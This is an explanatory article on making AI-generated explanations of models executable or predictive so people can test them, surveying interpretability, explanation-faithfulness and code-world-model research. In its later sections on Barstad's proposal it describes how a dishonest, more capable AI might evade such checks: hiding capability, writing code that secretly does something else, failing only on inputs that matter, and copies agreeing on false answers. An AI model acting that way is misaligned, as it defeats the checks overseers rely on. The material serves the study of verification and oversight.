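# Requiring AI-generated explanations to be executable or predictive so that humans can check them

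## What are executable and predictive explanations?

An executable explanation is a program or simulator that represents what an AI model does, which a person can run and compare with the model. A predictive explanation is a prediction of what the model will do on cases nobody has tried yet. Both are alternatives to the usual few sentences of prose, and both matter most when the reader cannot tell whether an explanation is true by reading it.

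That situation is common with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The rules such a model follows come from training rather than from its developers, and they are spread over billions of calculations for every word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the company does not understand how its own Claude models do most of what they do. So people ask other AI systems to explain a model, or ask the model about itself, and get fluent answers. One response is to accept these answers only in a form that can fail a test.

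### Who explains what to whom

The helper is the AI system that produces the explanation. The target is what the explanation describes, which may be a whole model, one part of it, or a single pattern of behaviour. The checker is the person or weaker AI system that decides whether to accept the explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls the helper an "explainer". Li, Guo and colleagues also trained a copy of one model to describe the internals of the original, so the helper and target can start out as the same system. The checker is usually the weakest of the three, since a checker who could work out the explanation alone would have little need for a helper.

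Some explanations target part of a language model, such as a neuron. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them as long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network that contributes one number to such a list. Neurons are awkward to explain because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

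An attention head is a component that sets how much each token draws on the tokens around it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists heads that link verbs to their direct objects and heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" and a later "A", the model predicts "B". A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations, in effect a mixture of many neurons. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from only a few such directions. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the training requires this and that somebody has to label the features afterwards.

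### One mistake, explained four ways

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case small enough to follow in full, which their automated search through real user conversations turned up. A user gave Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, a 50-line animation script to explain. The script contains this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
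  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The parameter called max is therefore not the maximum. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the researchers drew 30 answers to the same prompt, and 26 contained the mistake.

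A helper that answers in free prose might write that the parameter names misled Gemma, because "max" and "min" sound like the limits of a range and Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. The checker then judges whether this is plausible, and the explanation fails only if it contradicts itself or something the checker already knows. This test is weak here because other explanations sound just as plausible. The surrounding animation code might have confused the model, or Gemma might have noticed the odd naming but avoided calling it a bug to stay agreeable.

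To make an advance prediction, the helper must name a case and state its outcome before anyone checks it. The case is often a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that shows whether the behaviour changes too. The checker runs the target on the changed input, and the explanation fails if the result differs from the prediction. For randomNum, the counterfactual renames the parameters a and b and changes nothing else. If the names caused the mistake, it should go away. With the new names, 1 answer in 30 contained the mistake.

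Karvonen and colleagues also specify in advance how much the error rate must change for the mistake to count as having gone away. Their written claim contains a yes-or-no question that identifies the mistake, the original rate of about 87%, a description of the edit, and a prediction that the edit will move the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The renaming moved it by 83 points. The animation-code explanation failed the same test, since Gemma's error rate was 93% when it saw the function with no script around it. The result for the agreeableness explanation is less clear. When the prompt explicitly asked for bugs, Gemma still got the range wrong 43% of the time, and the AI system running the experiments recorded the hypothesis as refuted. But the rate had fallen by 44 points, which the 30-point rule would count as a real effect. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing these numbers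 could therefore either accept or reject the explanation.

In a looser variant, the helper writes prose and someone else derives the predictions from it. The explanation is then judged by its simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a recipient of the explanation can predict the model's outputs.

A program removes the need for a human reader in that step because it returns a prediction for every input it accepts. The checker runs the program and the target on the same large set of inputs and counts the disagreements. The program fails if it does not run or disagrees with the target more often than the agreed margin allows. The following program is an illustration; Karvonen and colleagues gave their explanation in words.

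```
LIMIT_WORDS = {"max", "min", "upper", "lower"}

def gemma_gets_range_wrong(first, second):
    return first in LIMIT_WORDS and second in LIMIT_WORDS
```

According to this program, Gemma makes the mistake when both names are words for a limit, and otherwise does not. The experiments covered seven pairs of names.

| Parameter names | Error rate measured by Karvonen and colleagues | Output of the illustrative program |
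|---|---|---|
| max, min | 87% | wrong |
| upper, lower | 57% | wrong |
| range, offset | 20% | right |
| a, min | 17% | right |
| multiplier, offset | 10% | right |
| max, offset | 7% | right |
| a, b | 3% | right |

The program picks the more frequent outcome for all seven pairs. If each pair counts equally, it agrees with about 84% of Gemma's individual answers. Its faults are also easy to find. It returns only yes or no, so it treats 57% and 87% alike. It also ignores the rest of the prompt, so it predicts a mistake when the user asks for bugs, even though Gemma is right more than half the time in that case. The prose explanation has both gaps, but a sympathetic reader fills them in without noticing.

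The agreement in the table is still weak evidence, because anyone who can see these seven rates can write a program that fits them. A proper test needs held-out data, meaning cases that the helper does not see while writing the explanation and that the checker uses afterwards. The a/b result is weak support for the finished prose explanation for the same reason, since the helper ran that experiment before writing it. A checker could hold back the pair "high" and "low". Most readers of the prose would expect Gemma to make mistakes with those names, but the program returns "right" because neither word is on its list. One of these predictions must be wrong, and 30 answers from Gemma would be good evidence of which.

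Real executable explanations are more ambitious than this one. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that imitate individual attention heads. They chose between candidate programs by how well each one fit held-out text.

In a proposer–verifier pair, one system makes a claim and provides supporting material, and a separate system or procedure tests the claim and accepts or rejects it. The checker either acts as the verifier or relies on its verdict. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built such a pair from language models, training a small model to judge a larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems.

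*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines two properties that such a pair should have when the proposer solves problems. Completeness means that the verifier accepts the proposer's answer whenever it is correct. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, including one that an adversary has written to deceive it. Soundness is more demanding because it has to hold against arguments nobody has thought of yet.

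To illustrate with randomNum again, the proposer might claim that renaming only the two parameters lowers the error rate by at least 30 percentage points, and attach both versions of the script. The verifier compares the scripts line by line to confirm that only the names differ. It then draws 30 fresh answers from Gemma for each version, applies the same yes-or-no question to all 60, and subtracts one error rate from the other. It would wrongly accept the claim if the comparison missed a second change that the proposer had slipped in and that actually caused the drop. Another possible error is rejecting a true claim because the yes-or-no question misclassified enough answers to hide the drop. If the verifier only read the proposer's argument and found it convincing, the explanation would still be free prose, with the verifier as its reader.

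### Matching the behaviour and matching the computation

The randomNum experiments show when Gemma makes the mistake, but not what happens inside Gemma when it does. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test. Their explanation does not require Gemma to contain a list of four limit words. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In his example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

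Claude's mental arithmetic is another example. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. If a helper turned that answer into a program for column addition, the program would return 95, and the correct sum for any other pair of numbers. Comparing outputs could not distinguish the program from the model on any sum that Claude gets right, but the program would still be a false account of how Claude computes it. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in testing pass a behavioural test equally well.

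To test a claim about a model's internal computation, researchers have to intervene on that computation. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then uses that to reach Austin. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features partway through should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. If Claude had memorised the answer to the whole question, there would have been no Texas step for the swap to change. This test also checks a prediction about a counterfactual, but the researchers changed the model's activations instead of the question.

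*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of intervening on a component shows that the component matters, but can fit several accounts of what it does. For instance, when researchers switch off an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with the response of those later components. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the exact operation the component is supposed to perform, then predicting where the effect will appear and what should stay the same.

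The distinction between internal and behavioural matches also depends on whether the target is the whole model or one part of it. Hayes and colleagues first compared each program's attention pattern with that of the real head. They then replaced the heads with the programs in the running model and measured how well the model still worked. The second test changes the model's internals but treats the head as a closed box, since the program derives its pattern from the words of the sentence while the head derives its pattern from activations. The match is therefore internal to the model but only behavioural for the head.

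How much of this a checker needs depends on the use. A programmer who wants Gemma to describe the function correctly can simply rename the parameters. An auditor who wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a safety test has a harder task. Karvonen and colleagues say this question has no clean counterfactual, and Šekrst and Geld give a reason: an edit that makes a test look more realistic also makes it less artificial and less like a benchmark, and a model might respond to any of these changes without having any belief about being tested.

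## Why not accept a good explanation in prose?

A checker should accept a helper's account of a model only after it has survived a test it could have failed. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, that is, without matching what produced the behaviour, and people accept convincing explanations even when they are wrong. Vague prose fits so many outcomes that no result counts against it. An explanation improves a decision only if it makes the claim easier to verify.

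### Convincing and faithful are different things

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible ones, but this training doesn't make them faithful to the model they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

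They argue that reading more carefully does not help, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

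*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how poorly people can tell a report from a rationalisation. Participants saw answers that DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long "reasoning trace" before it answers, gave to hard science and mathematics problems. Some also saw that trace, while others saw a justification that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. In 83% of cases, participants said V3's text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's trace, although V3 had played no part in reaching the answer.

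A newer method from Anthropic tests explanations during training, but it leaves room for the same problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The first copy received a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a good match shows only that the description identifies the activation, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. The rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, but a false description that led to the same numbers would score just as high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training.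 The descriptions also contained invented details, at a rate that training did not reduce, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026).

A demand for proven faithfulness would rule out programs as well as prose. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through substitutes that rest on different assumptions and sometimes give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this difficulty, because every explanation simplifies and so will depart from the model somewhere. They recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

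### Prose that no result could contradict

A claim can also be too vague to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, start from the claim that neurons which respond to one particular feature are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, since nobody has said what the network would look like if it were false. They then strengthen it in stages:

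- If such neurons matter, networks should contain some. This could fail, but finding a few would not show that the network uses them.
- Switching them off should lower the network's accuracy.
- Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selectively each neuron responds. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons, removing that should do greater damage.

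The last version names the experiment, the size of the effect and the rival explanation. All the versions are in English, so the improvement comes from the last version's more specific claims.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, build on this and ask that claims also be reproducible and predictive. They imagine a neuron that is active whenever a translation model picks the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" fit the data equally well, but only the first means that the model infers gender from profession. The two explanations predict different behavior on sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor. Prose is not the only form of explanation that falls short. Lee and colleagues rate four families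 of technical methods against their three standards and find that none meets them all.

A team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron responds to everything that fits the description and to nothing else.

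The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on an instance of "Thursday" and active on a sentence about Philadelphia. OpenAI's scores for these descriptions did not predict Huang and colleagues' results (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can score so highly. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of excerpts do, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, and such a specific word is even rarer in real text.

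Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they take for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as random ones, though those with descriptions about numbers did so somewhat more often. Neurons chosen by measuring activity on the relevant words changed the answers far more often. However, they found no single neuron whose replacement changed the behaviour, so part of the problem is the choice to explain individual neurons, which a program describing one neuron would share.

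Huang and colleagues had to decide what the descriptions meant before they could test them. It was unclear, for example, whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" included question marks, and more than 30% of the descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to". The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of the test, so the error rates above come from the cases where the meaning was clearest. They suggested a programming language as a better medium.

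These numbers are too old to show how a helper from 2026 would perform. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger models write better descriptions, though many were still inaccurate. Researchers have also largely moved from describing neurons to describing learned features, and they now test the descriptions as part of the process. *SAGE* (2025) uses a group of GPT-5 agents to write descriptions and scores each one by whether new text written to fit it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write the descriptions and applies the same kind of test. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) comes closest to Huang and colleagues' suggestion by replacing sentences with a structured language, while the others keep English and add tests that a description can fail.

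### People follow convincing errors

Untested prose would be less of a problem if readers caught its mistakes themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge the truth of factual claims that other people had written to mislead. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, with either no help or one of four kinds of help. The verdict in ChatGPT's explanations was correct for 78% of the claims.

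On average, the explanations worked well. Participants who read them were right 74% of the time, against 59% with no help, and took about a minute per claim. Those who read Wikipedia passages instead were right 73% of the time but needed two and a half minutes. These averages don't show how participants did when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
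|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, which a more careful writer would avoid. Showing arguments on both sides removed most of the harm, but it lowered accuracy on the nearly four in five claims where the original explanation was right.

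The study by Palod and colleagues is a useful update because ChatGPT has improved a great deal since the summer of 2023. In each group, 25 people each judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong. People given no explanation accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those given a one-sided justification accepted 74% and 58%, and those given arguments for and against accepted 68% and 47%. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade without informing is stronger than their figures support. The one-sided justification mostly increased acceptance of right answers, and people who read the reasoning trace judged as many answers correctly as people who read both sides (60.4%). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 4 or 7 points could easily be chance.

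The danger is clearer when an AI argues for a falsehood on purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could move belief substantially in either direction, and participants rated the ones that promoted a conspiracy as more informative. Later corrections reversed the effect.

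The participants in these experiments all judged claims about the world or answers to problems. Someone checking an explanation of a model's internals has less background knowledge to rely on, so the problem may well be worse in that case, but these experiments did not measure that.

### An explanation helps when the reader can check it

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Fok and Weld (2023) offer a general reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help a person and an AI adviser decide better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the advice.

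Fok and Weld's model case is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, the person must trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check can only confirm the AI's claim, since a bad route does not prove that there is no good one. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect a route to the chosen exit to be little help, whereas the shortest routes to all three would let the person compare them.

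Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the human and AI together beat both the human and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the other three, people also achieved it when given only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Because Fok and Weld sorted results that were already in print, the pattern illustrates their thesis more than it tests it. It also offers little support for a ban on prose, because four of the five successes used explanations in natural language.

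Fok and Weld add that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a valid route through the maze is useful however the AI found it. Their argument works here because the maze-solver wants to know about the maze. Checking a claim about a model means comparing it with the model, which also tests the explanation's faithfulness, at least to the model's behaviour. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions and exclude debugging and auditing, so applying it to explanations of models goes beyond their 29 results.

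A checker can also ask a helper what its prose means, as people usually do when a sentence is vague. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning should count as evidence. Suppose a helper claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's 50 requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails at least one time in 50, whatever the helper says. Asking the helper to clarify its claim gives no such assurance. The answer may show the organiser where to look next, but under the paper's rules only passed checks count towards acceptance.

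The argument therefore shows that prose is not sufficient evidence, but it doesn't rule out other uses. Prose can convey purpose and context that a program may be unable to express, and models' explanations of themselves carry some information about what they will do next. Prose is also a good source of hypotheses, which is the role Leavitt and Morcos give to intuition. Šekrst and Geld recount a case in which descriptions from Anthropic's method suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers investigated and found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

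A description in ordinary English can sometimes be tested directly, in an experiment that could contradict it. One description, from partway through a rhyming couplet, was that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and used the difference between the two activations to steer Claude. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse".

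## Is it safer to ask an AI for a program than for an answer?

A program is safer than an answer when people can test it on cases like the ones they care about. Otherwise it protects them much less than it seems to. Most of the helpers described so far were at worst mistaken, so the tests only had to catch honest errors. In 2022, Tor Økland Barstad considered the harder case of an AI that is far more capable than its users and may only be pretending to help them.

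In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Barstad argued that even a dishonest AI would learn to give answers that look good to people, because people reward such answers in training. Some answers are hard to fake. For example, an AI can hardly appear to prove a mathematical conjecture without proving it. Barstad wants to make answers to other requests harder to fake too. He assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the output people choose to read and run, which a commenter called the biggest difficulty in the plan.

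His simplest example is chess. Instead of asking for a good move and the reasons for it, the user asks for a program that searches for good moves. A weak player cannot judge the move or the reasons, but can run the program against other chess programs and see how often it wins. Barstad's name for this is a "Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program":

- *Specialized* means that the program handles one kind of task, with input from one domain in a fixed format.
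- *Transparent* means that it is no harder to understand than the task requires. Its code comes in separate modules, and any neural network inside it has a limited role.
- *Verifiable* means that people can check its behaviour, whether by proof, by tests of its parts or by comparing its output with real data. This is a matter of degree.

When the question is how an AI model behaves, such a program is an executable explanation.

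### What a program makes harder to fake

An AI that answers a single question only has to make that one answer fit its lie. A chess program has to choose a move in every position, so lying about one position takes extra code to treat it differently, which a reader might notice. Asking for a program therefore helps against a lie added to a correct program, but not against an omission, because leaving out a rule makes the program shorter and more uniform.

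The AI also has to write the program before it knows which positions people will enter. Barstad adds that nobody should ask the same copy of the AI for both the program and the move, since it could then make them agree. But the AI doesn't need to know the questions in advance if it can write a program that recognises the ones that matter when they arrive. It can also infer the subject of the questions from a narrow request, such as one for a power grid simulator. Barstad's partial remedy is to have different systems write small modules, so that no single system can tell what the whole program is for.

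People can read a short program for one task more easily than they can study a neural network. Barstad argues that a superintelligent AI would arouse suspicion if it returned needlessly obscure code. But people would be suspicious only if they knew how clear the code could have been, and he accepts that an AI might hide how capable it is. The same commenter objected that the AI could write code that appears to do one thing but does another.

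Testing the program on data the AI has never seen is a stronger safeguard, because it does not depend on how well anyone understands the code. But good results on a sample are weak evidence of how the program handles inputs unlike any in the sample, and a dishonest author would make it fail on those inputs. So far, researchers have measured how well such tests work when the author is honest.

### Simulators that AI has already written

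Language models now write simulators of games and other small environments, which researchers call code world models. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the basic format, a Python function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Each step is a transition, and the program's accuracy is the share of recorded transitions it predicts correctly. As the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out, the language model writes the code but is not involved in running it, so people can inspect and replay the simulator separately. A simulator with the right rules also stays accurate however many steps it predicts, whereas *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) notes that errors build up in learned simulators.

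Google DeepMind has built something very close to Barstad's chess example. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five playthroughs. Gemini wrote a simulator, and the researchers turned the recorded transitions into tests. Gemini then revised its code using the error messages until every test passed or it ran out of attempts. A standard search program chose moves by trying out possible continuations in the simulator.

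The researchers then tested each simulator on 10,000 transitions from 100 new matches. Gemini produced a correct simulator for all five games without hidden information, including a chess variant invented for the study. For the other five games, which involve hidden information such as an opponent's cards, Gemini also wrote code that guesses what is hidden. A guess counts as correct if it fits what the player has seen.

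| Game | Recorded transitions predicted | New transitions predicted | Correct guesses in new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Gemini had still not captured gin rummy's complicated scoring phase after 500 attempts, but the tests exposed this failure before anyone relied on the program. A more worrying failure appeared when the researchers also removed the hidden information from the records that Gemini learned from. The guessing code for Bargaining then passed every test on the recorded games, but only 67% of its guesses were correct in new games.

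The search program with Gemini's simulator beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. Asking for a program therefore usually gave moves that were at least as good, and people could also test the program. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports the same comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, in which the simulator won 29 of 30 games of Connect Four.

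Aguilar Martín then looked for a program that passes its tests but is still wrong in the cases that matter. He took the chess variant from the DeepMind study, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general, and added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive 100 moves. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of games between competent ones. He gave GPT-5.4 mini the rules without the tiebreak, along with about 40 random games for its program to match. The chance that the tiebreak decides none of 40 such games is (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰, or about 36%.

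In 20 attempts, nine programs passed every test, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had decided none of the recorded games. Those programs scored 34.5% against an opponent that knew the full rules, counting a draw as half a win, while programs written from the complete rules scored 47.1%. Other mistakes in the nine programs could explain some of the gap, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that lacked only the tiebreak. It scored 40.4%, and a player with the full rules scored 49.5%, even though a program without the tiebreak is right about more than 98% of the positions it considers during play.

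GPT-5.4 did not work out the missing rule even when it was given positions in which the tiebreak applied. Better-chosen tests did help in a small game that Aguilar Martín built by hand. A faulty program passed 8,156 checks drawn from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed it. But this test requires a trusted, competent player, which people who turn to an AI for help may not have.

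Writing a program is not enough by itself. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent writes a Python model of each game, checks it against everything it has seen, simplifies it and uses it to plan. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares versions of the agent to find out which parts helped. With GPT-5.5, agents that kept written notes did better than agents that also had to maintain a program. Agents whose program had to reproduce every past observation exactly came first in all four settings of the main study, sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. These agents also received templates and checking tools, so the checks may not explain all of their advantage. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest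 effort setting, written notes were enough to finish every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

### When more than one program passes

Barstad offers several replies to the worry that a program might pass its tests and still be wrong. One is to look for special cases that the task does not need. A calculator with separate circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, and other AIs could search a program for anything similar. Simplifying can also improve a program that is merely clumsy. When Rodionov told agents to replace special cases with shared rules, their scores rose in three of four settings, though not in the weakest. But this check can mislead, as in Aguilar Martín's game, where the wrong program is simpler and the tiebreak looks like an unnecessary special case.

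Another reply is to have several AIs, and people where possible, write the program independently and then compare the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how independent such programs are by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program and tended to fail on the same inputs. This time, coding agents running 23 different models wrote 69 versions, of which 48 passed an initial round of 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

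A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. About 68% of the possible trios made no mistakes, while the rest averaged about 416, slightly worse than a single version. Comparing programs therefore works very well or hardly at all, depending on whether the agents that wrote them misread the specification in the same way. These agents also had no reason to fail deliberately, whereas copies of one dishonest AI might agree on the same false answer.

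Barstad's most useful suggestion is to test the requirements as well as the program, by checking whether two programs could meet every requirement and still give different answers to the question that matters. If they could, meeting the requirements doesn't show that a program's answer is correct.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a steel beam will sag under 10 tonnes, but can safely load it only up to 4. The measured sag is 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm at 1, 2, 3 and 4 tonnes. One AI supplies program A. The engineer asks a second AI for a program that also matches the measurements but predicts a different sag from program A at 10 tonnes, and receives program B.

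```
def sag_a(load):
    return 2 * load

def sag_b(load):
    if load <= 5:
        return 2 * load
    return 10 + 8 * (load - 5)
```

Both programs match all four measurements, but at 10 tonnes, A returns 20 mm and B returns 50 mm. The measurements therefore do not determine the answer at 10 tonnes.

The engineer could now require the sag to be proportional to the load. Every program that passes must then return 20 mm, because the measurement at 1 tonne fixes the ratio. That answer could still be wrong, because steel bends much more easily once it starts to give way. If this beam gives way at 5 tonnes, the new requirement would rule out the correct program, B. Rejecting programs that seem to have needless special cases would also rule out B, because it contains an exception.

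Some restriction on the form of the program is unavoidable. Without one, somebody can always add an exception for the case in question, and the checker will always find that two programs can disagree. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), for example, gives a language model recorded transitions from an environment whose code and physical parameters the model cannot see, and asks for several competing programs. At least one must be a simple baseline, and none may have more than 12 constants.

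If the second AI finds no rival program, there may be none, or the AI may have missed it or kept quiet about it. Barstad would reward AIs for finding disagreements, so that an AI would lose out to its competitors if it hid one. A successful search is much easier to interpret, because the checker can run both programs and see the disagreement. In Aguilar Martín's game, a rival program with the tiebreak would have shown the checker which rule to ask about.

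### Questions that nobody can test

The beam at 10 tonnes is a mild example of a question whose answer people cannot safely check. Barstad gives more extreme ones, such as how a person would respond to any argument an AI might invent, or whether a machine would copy a strawberry molecule by molecule without causing harm. People can check whether a number is prime, or whether a program predicts the results of past experiments, but he concedes that most of the requests worth making are ones they cannot safely check. He hopes people can learn which requirements reliably produce good programs on questions they can check, and then rely on those requirements for the rest. None of the experiments above tests whether this works.

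The real world is also much messier than chess, whose rules anyone can write down completely. Programmers once tried to capture human expertise in hand-written rules, but their systems failed because real situations were too complex. Barstad replies that a superintelligent AI could write far larger and subtler sets of rules than people can, though he describes his optimism about this as a gut feeling.

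David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, proposed building a model of the world that people can inspect. Kolly and Segerie explain the original plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread. Advanced language models would translate scientific knowledge into a formal simulation, which people would verify line by line. People would also write down which outcomes to avoid, using the same formal language. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation and prove limits on how often it could cause those outcomes before letting it act in the real world.

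The plan does not require a complete theory of physics or human values. Davidad's example is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. But the simulation has to be accurate wherever the AI might do harm, and Kolly and Segerie doubt that anyone knows how much of the biosphere and human society it would have to include. The simulation also has to handle uncertainties that nobody can put a probability on. The mathematics davidad chose for this was so new that, by one estimate, only three people in the world fully understood it, which would leave very few people able to check the simulation line by line.

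Davidad later directed *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI for the task. The programme moved £18m from that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and gave £22m to eight cybersecurity projects instead. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Davidad as an adviser. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis (2026), she adds that governments have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through verified systems. She still hopes to extend the methods to power grids and medical devices, but the funding ends in 2027.

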